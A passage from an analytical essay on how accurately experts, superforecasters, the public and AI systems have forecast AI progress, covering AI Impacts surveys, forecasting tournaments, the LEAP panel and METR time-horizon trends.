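When experts disagree widely, a reader who picks one at random should expect a large error. This doesn't prove that every expert forecasts badly, since half of them might be exactly right, and it doesn't show how accurate the group's mean is. Armstrong and Sotala's argument shows that the title of expert can't be what makes a date accurate if people who hold it give dates fifty years apart. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a group that unanimously predicts 2055 may still be wrong by forty years.

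### Asking a whole field

An archive contains only the predictions that people chose to publish. A survey can avoid this selection bias by asking a defined population the same question, if enough people reply. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, published in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

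AI Impacts runs the longest series of such surveys. It invites researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and has kept most of its questions nearly identical since 2016. The table shows the date by which, according to the combined answers, there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | Years ahead |
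|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary of the second survey, gave 2059 instead of 2060. It also stated that respondents were to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, a condition that press reports can easily omit. A researcher who expects a war or a long moratorium on AI might answer 2047 to this question but give a much later date if simply asked when human-level AI will come.

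Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs, then averaged the curves. Each date in the table is the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%, not the median of respondents' answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

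Two defensible ways of averaging forecasts can give very different dates. Suppose, as an invented example, that one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within 10 years, another thinks there is a 50% chance within 90, and each believes the chance is the same every year until it arrives. Averaging their two dates gives 50 years. Averaging their probabilities year by year gives a 50% chance after only about 25 years, because by then the first researcher's probability is over 80% and the second's is 17%.

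One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a post presenting the 2023 results, complained that only 15% of invited researchers had responded, and suspected that those with little interest in AI risk had never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce this kind of bias, and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but organisers can compare only characteristics they know for everyone they invited, and they don't know the opinions of people who didn't answer.

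Going from 738 respondents to 2,778 reduces the error due to chance, but the error due to who chose to reply may stay as large as before. If half of the respondents hold some view, they make up 7.5% of the people invited, so the share of all invitees who hold it could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%, though such extremes are very unlikely.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 survey also asked when it would be feasible for machines to take over every occupation. Grace and colleagues report a combined answer of 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, with dates of 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations.

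The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, discussed the results of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, because each saw only some of the questions. The survey records 1,714 answers to the question about "every task". But the question about "occupations", which is logically almost the same, drew answers decades apart from these, even though both samples came from one profession and answered in the same month. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, and how hard it would be to replace them, whereas "every task" is too abstract to bring these difficulties to mind.

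Newspapers and policymakers usually see only one of the two dates. In its 2022 summary, AI Impacts called its own headline figure biased because the figure left out the occupation question, which had produced much later answers in 2016. A reader who saw 2116 first would have a very different idea of what AI researchers expect.

Another change of wording moved the dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents how many years it will take until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the probability that the milestone will happen within a fixed number of years. The answers should match, but in 2016 the median respondent in the first group expected the chance of human-level AI to reach 50% in 40 years, while the median respondent in the second group gave it a 30% chance within 40 years.

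Converting the 30% into a date shows how big this gap is. If the chance is the same every year, a 30% chance within 40 years means a yearly chance of about 0.9%, and the total reaches 50% after 78 years. By this rough calculation, asking for a probability instead of a year nearly doubled the predicted wait. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because a forecaster would probably expect the yearly chance to change over time.

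The organisers saw the same pattern for most of the narrower tasks in the survey, and when they tried the questions on paid online workers. But in a later check of ten tasks, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two.

People who know the answer to a question usually give the same answer when the wording changes. An astronomer who knows when the next solar eclipse is due will be right whether asked what year it will happen or how likely it is within ten years. The size of these effects suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot, starting from whatever information the question gave them.

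Some topics in the surveys get more stable answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes had medians of 5% in 2023, and the fourth had a median of 10%. This consistency makes it more likely that the surveys measured a real opinion, but it isn't evidence that the opinion is correct. People may also write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

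### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, and the obvious explanation is that researchers saw what it could do and changed their minds.

Part of the jump could come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts drew its 2023 sample from six conferences and journals, up from two the year before. But the date for all occupations also came forward, by 48 years, and VentureBeat reported earlier forecasts for 21 of 32 narrower tasks. Because the organisers repeated the wording, any fixed distortion it caused should largely cancel out when we compare one year with the next. The surveys are probably more reliable as evidence that researchers had become more optimistic about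 the pace of AI than as evidence for any particular date.

Someone with a wide range of possible dates in 2022 could reasonably have moved the middle of that range by 13 years after a surprise. That is still a large correction to a date that had barely changed in six years. A government that had planned around 2060 on the advice of 738 researchers would have learned little more than a year later that the profession's estimate was now 2047. The new date was only 24 years away, within the 16-to-25-year window that held many of the archive's predictions.

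AI experts seem to have remained too cautious even after this correction. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024, with 1,580 respondents, but had not published the results by October 2025. They later appeared as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Forecasts in the field once moved 13 years in 14 months, so a reader in 2026 can't assume that the same researchers would still give the answers they gave in 2024.

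### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Nobody can score the dates for human-level AI yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at StarCraft. Many of the dates predicted for these tasks have passed. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

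In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, an analyst scored its median forecasts. The analyst allowed a year for the laboratory's work and looked at what researchers had expected within five and a half years. Read roughly, the forecasts had about nine of the 32 tasks becoming feasible in that time. The analyst judged that AI systems had publicly achieved ten.

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. For comparison, the analyst worked out what they would have scored if every forecast had been later or earlier by the same factor:

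| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long as researchers said | 0.26 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| **What researchers said** | **0.21** |
| Every task arrives 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task arrives 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 |

So the researchers judged the overall pace well, but they were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. Four of the eight tasks to which the researchers gave at least even odds came true, compared with six of the other 24. That suggests some skill at picking tasks, but with so few of them the difference could easily be luck.

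The analyst was more favourable on this point, because randomly reassigning the same forecasts among the tasks had produced a much worse score of 0.31. That score came from a single random reassignment, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. The scoring method also made the researchers' score worse, because it rounded their probabilities down. If they had given a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, it was recorded as 10%.

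Readers of the analysis disputed several verdicts. One thought speech transcription had not yet reached human level, but the analyst replied that the survey required only the level of a typical person. Others argued about whether a system trained on vast amounts of public code could count as writing a sorting program from a few examples, as the question required. After such objections, the analyst changed two verdicts, on StarCraft and on explaining moves in games, and the researchers' score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

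The most awkward case was writing a high-scoring high-school essay. The analyst had found no good evidence that ChatGPT could do it, but later conceded that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released around the same time, probably could. Counting this task as achieved would move the score to 0.24, hardly better than giving every task a 50% chance.

The word "feasible" caused a different problem, because a forecast about what a laboratory could do if it tried can be right without anyone finding out. Researchers had been confident that AI would soon beat people at the game Angry Birds, and the analyst marked them wrong because no system had. But it seems that no leading laboratory had seriously tried, so the published score may be too harsh.

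Even if every verdict were beyond dispute, the 32 tasks would be weaker evidence than they seem. Several of the ten successes, including answering open-ended questions and writing code, are far from independent because they came from the same advance in language models. The researchers' forecasts were more accurate than altered versions of them, but that does not come close to showing genuine expertise, partly because nobody asked informed outsiders the same questions in 2016.

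One critic at first agreed that the researchers were well calibrated, but changed their mind after looking at the 2022 survey. Respondents had predicted that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT accomplished some of them within months, and AI systems had already accomplished at least one before the survey came out. The critic now thought the good result from 2016 looked like luck. The analyst agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad and that respondents seemed poorly informed about recent work in their own field, but noted that some forecasts had moved in the right direction. For example, the median forecast for AI that could answer open-ended questions well had fallen from ten years away to about three.

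## Tournaments and panels: forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

Unlike the 2016 survey, several later projects asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters the same questions, and some also asked the public. A few of these questions have now been resolved. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### A contest on four benchmarks

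In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his group opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well systems recognise what is happening in a video and how well they classify images altered to fool them. Professional forecasters from the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes.

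*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to altered images improved more slowly than expected.

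The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the forecasts closed. If they had been scored a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, a score on one fixed date is weak evidence of whether a forecaster had the right general idea. Still, the forecasters had given almost no probability to a jump of this size within the year, and they had not expected scores above 50% until 2025.

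Steinhardt had some evidence against blaming the error on careless forecasters or on Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast MATH scores in 2026 using any distribution they liked. The score that AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

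Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had found the forecasts surprisingly aggressive, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond the systems' abilities. But no researcher had registered a forecast in advance, so he invited them to do so for the following year.

The second round is a small experiment on feedback, because everyone could see the first year's results before forecasting again. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own distributions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both near the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range for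 the second year running. Their July 2022 median for MMLU the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

One researcher forecast well after a year of results, while a crowd of professional forecasters with the same results repeated its mistake on one of two questions. This is weak evidence that feedback helps researchers more than it helps professional forecasters. Steinhardt based his low opinion of researchers' forecasts in 2022 on informal conversations, whereas in 2023 he judged formal forecasts that people had volunteered, in some cases for money. He thought that effort and self-selection explained much of the difference. One participant also suspected that some of the Hypermind forecasts were left over from the year before.

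Steinhardt probably learned more from checking his reasoning than from the two scores. In advance, he had listed the improvements that might raise the MATH record and estimated how much each would add. He named most of the right ones, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and that a new record-holder might use less specialised mathematical data than the old one. A forecaster who had written down only a final percentage could not have found these mistakes.

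### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, during Steinhardt's second round. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were domain experts, though other accounts reverse those two numbers. The experts came from several fields, and only some were AI experts.

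Participants answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They exchanged arguments and revised their answers in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite these rewards, the experts and the other participants did little to change each other's minds about the long-run threats. The experts remained more worried, above all about AI.

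By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and four of them allow a direct comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

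| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four outcomes surprised both groups, and each surprised the superforecasters more. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the whole set a probability of about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That ratio would make a reader who had thought the two groups equally reliable on AI almost certain that the experts were better.

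However, the four outcomes were not independent, since a better language model scores higher on all of these tests. If they reflect a single surprise about how fast language models improved, the evidence is about as strong as one row of the table, between two and four to one. The true ratio is somewhere between that and 65 to one, probably near the lower end.

Even if the AI experts had a real advantage on these questions, it may not have come from skill. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% by 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had not taken this into account. The AI experts may have done better only because they heard about the result in time. Some people in the field also learn results before they are public. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind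 contest declined to forecast MMLU after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public. Being well informed is a good reason to listen to someone about next year's benchmarks, but this kind of information quickly becomes less useful for forecasts further ahead.

The results on climate technology suggest another explanation for the experts' lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a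 lot from it. If so, AI experts were more accurate in 2025 because AI happened to be the technology that sped up.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile of participants.

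Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues", so they fell short of genuine expertise. The baselines had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely disasters that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, though "no change" would have been a poor forecast for the MATH benchmark. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat "the trend continues", and the evidence that it beat "no change" is weak.

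The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust more. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Accuracy up to 2025 doesn't identify the more reliable estimates of AI catastrophe, because the most accurate forecasters disagree about catastrophe as much as everyone else.

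Skill may still matter on long-run questions despite the missing correlation. With 38 questions, many of them related, much of the variation in people's scores is luck, which weakens any correlation with those scores. Suppose true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with some view about AI risk, but nine-tenths of the variation in scores was chance. The correlation with the measured scores would then be 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.09. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

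More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute started LEAP in June 2025 to ask such questions every month instead of once. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their answers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About a thousand members of the public answered one early round. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each person estimates the 25th,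 50th and 75th percentiles, so the organisers can score the width of a forecast as well as its centre.

Repeated answers from the same people should eventually show whether they learn, but so far the panel mostly shows how much they disagree. On questions where people could express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, with small differences that were rarely significant. The similarity between computer scientists and economists suggests that technical knowledge of AI did not strongly shape these forecasts.

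In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel himself, compared its forecasts with events. His results, together with the institute's figures, look like this:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
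| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Even Todd, who was among the most optimistic forecasters, expected a score of only 32% at the end of 2026.

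The programming forecast failed even faster. Panelists answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that the benchmark's hard section then had only 15 problems. The leading models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, chance alone can easily move a score by 12 percentage points, but it cannot explain the gap between 14% and Todd's later figure of 53%.

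The time-horizon forecasts look better. The best measured value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and all three groups expected it to double or a little more by December. METR then published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Forecasting Research Institute noted that it was already close to the experts' median with more than seven months to go. The final figure will almost certainly be higher. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

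Todd concludes that almost everyone, including himself, forecast progress that was too slow. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. One reason he gives is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other is that he misread low scores. If a benchmark score improves by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

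Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes them look too cautious. A best-ever benchmark score can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026, but not yet too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too optimistic, but he could not mark it wrong in October. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Early scoring cannot explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but the claim that nearly all forecasts underestimated the pace of progress is less certain.

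Forecasters also did well in a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked its readers to predict AI progress during 2025 and received 421 responses. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasts were somewhat too high on one programming benchmark (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%). The worst benchmark forecast was for cybersecurity tasks, where respondents expected 62% and AI systems reached 82%.

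Most of these people had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Respondents who expected it later were just as accurate, and slightly more so in the sample, so expecting fast progress does not seem to explain why the group did well. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasts over a year or so were about equally accurate whichever view people held of the more distant future.

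The same forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the leading companies' yearly revenue rate to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI partly attributes the revenue miss to an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Benchmark results seem easier to forecast a year ahead than AI's commercial effects, at least for people who follow benchmarks closely. However, the panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro shows that a well-qualified group can still miss a benchmark result badly.

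### Mathematics as a test of insight questions

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven when AI researchers and forecasters began predicting when AI would first solve one.

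In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems until about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

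In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs on 21 November.

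In their written reasons, many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. That was the wrong base rate for AI systems that were improving every few months, though it is a sensible one for human mathematicians. Others argued that contest problems can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem needs deep new concepts that current AI could not produce. One expert in the field wrote that AI seemed unable to do such creative work "at all". Panelists with high forecasts cited the Olympiad medals, the rising FrontierMath scores, and a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

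Everyone could see the benchmark scores, but people disagreed about whether skill at problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them. Todd, too, had expected a larger gap between the two. Nobody had practised judging that gap and had their judgments scored, and knowing more mathematics or machine learning did not settle the question. As groups, experts, superforecasters and the public gave largely similar forecasts, but individual experts were far apart. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. Armstrong and Sotala's account of insight would lead us to expect this.

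The prize rules may explain some of the low forecasts for 2027 and 2030. They require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panelists thought this made the early dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Others interpreted "substantially assist" strictly. Neither reason justifies the forecasts of the survey respondents who named 2054.

These forecasts should count as one failure rather than several, since they all concern much the same event. A 50% chance over the 30 years to 2054, with the same chance each year, implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, which is when the Navier–Stokes solution came. That is close to the 5% that forecasters gave in summer 2026. The solution therefore counts about equally against both forecasts, even though a median of 2054 sounds much more wrong than a probability of 5%.

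When an event that forecasters gave a 5% chance happens, how much it counts against them depends on how much the reader already doubted them. Even with perfect calibration, such events happen one time in 20. Suppose a reader suspects that when these forecasters say 5% about AI, the event really happens 30% of the time. The event was six times as likely if that suspicion is right as it would be with perfect calibration. A reader who had given the suspicion even odds should now give it 86%, and one who had given it one chance in ten should now give it 40%.

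The failure is even weaker evidence if the reader went looking for failures. If perfectly calibrated forecasters make 20 independent forecasts of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the events happens, and people will write about that one. The failure also doesn't show what the right probability was. Forecasters outside OpenAI could not see what its unreleased models were doing, and 5% may have been reasonable on public information. The case against their judgement has to rest on the other misses in the same direction.

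### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast general questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, several were statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions from data series and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

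Metaculus had people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of top AI systems by an average of 1.25 points over 99 questions, a margin that could have been due to chance. A year earlier, the margin had been 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every AI system.

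But both kinds of forecaster have done badly on AI itself. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. He reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He lists failures, including the 5% forecast, but does not score the full set of forecasts, and the AI Digest survey shows that one could list successes too.

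One explanation is that good forecasters learn from ordinary questions that most things stay as they are, and developers pass this lesson on to AI systems. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own systems to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The advice is sound for elections and wars, as the success of the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament confirms, but it produces forecasts that are too low for a quantity that doubles several times a year. In Hogarth's terms, the setting where forecasters learned the lesson does not match the setting where they applied it.

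Some experts told Alexander that there may be no problem. A forecaster can use the right method and still be wrong many times in the same direction if the errors share a cause. Suppose each of ten benchmark results is equally likely to fall above or below a forecaster's median. All ten will fall above about once in 1,000 trials if they are independent, but half the time if a single cause, such as the success of a new training method, moves them together. Dozens of forecasts that were too low in 2025 and 2026 might therefore be the result of only one or two unlucky events.

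A shared cause can explain several misses in the same period better than it can explain misses in separate periods. Hypermind's forecasters gave well under 5% to the MATH result of 2022. Later that year, superforecasters gave an average of about 10% to the four AI outcomes that followed, and in 2026 forecasters gave 5% to a Millennium problem being solved. Each later group could see the earlier surprises before it made its forecast. If the forecasters were well calibrated, the probability of three such surprises in a row would be less than 1 in 4,000. That figure overstates the case, because these are three of the best-known failures and different people made the forecasts. Still, a flaw in method seems the more likely explanation for superforecasters, though not for the respondents to the AI Digest survey.

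The superforecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, so the defect can't simply be caution about technology. It may also be hard to correct. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey and made new predictions in January 2026, knowing how fast AI had improved in 2025. By early March her forecast of the time horizon already looked too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The pace had probably changed again by the time she made the new predictions.

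## Trend extrapolation and scenarios checked against later data

A few people forecast AI progress well in years when most tournament participants underestimated it. Many of them simply extended a trend and believed the result even when it seemed far-fetched. If that fully explains their success, they only matched a simple baseline that anyone could have used. They have genuine expertise if they are better than others at choosing which trend to extend or noticing when one is about to change.

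### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each task six times.

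METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in terms of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*):

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *α* reflects the system's ability, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even. If a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* is 0.6, its chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

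A system with a two-hour horizon can always complete some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than succeeding half the time on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. For example, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and those endpoints give doubling times of 6 and 2.5 months, so an estimate from two models is much less steady than one from a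 line fitted to many.

This procedure does not force the growth to be exponential, because it estimates each model's horizon without using the release date. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

### Seven months or four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. The table starts from a horizon of five hours at the end of 2025, roughly that of Opus 4.5.

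| End of | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 2027 | 54 hours | 320 hours (two working months) |
| 2028 | 180 hours (a working month) | 2,600 hours (over a working year) |
| 2030 | 1,900 hours (a working year) | 160,000 hours (80 working years) |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 for the end of 2026 and by a factor of 86 for 2030. The doubling time has much less effect on forecasts of when the horizon will reach a given length. The horizon reaches a working month after 35 months on the slower trend and after 20 on the faster one. A forecaster with the wrong doubling time can therefore be about a year off on the date of a milestone but very wrong about the state of AI in a particular year.

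The latest figures fit the faster trend better. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimated that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 would have given a date of spring 2028 for week-long tasks, about a year and a half too late.

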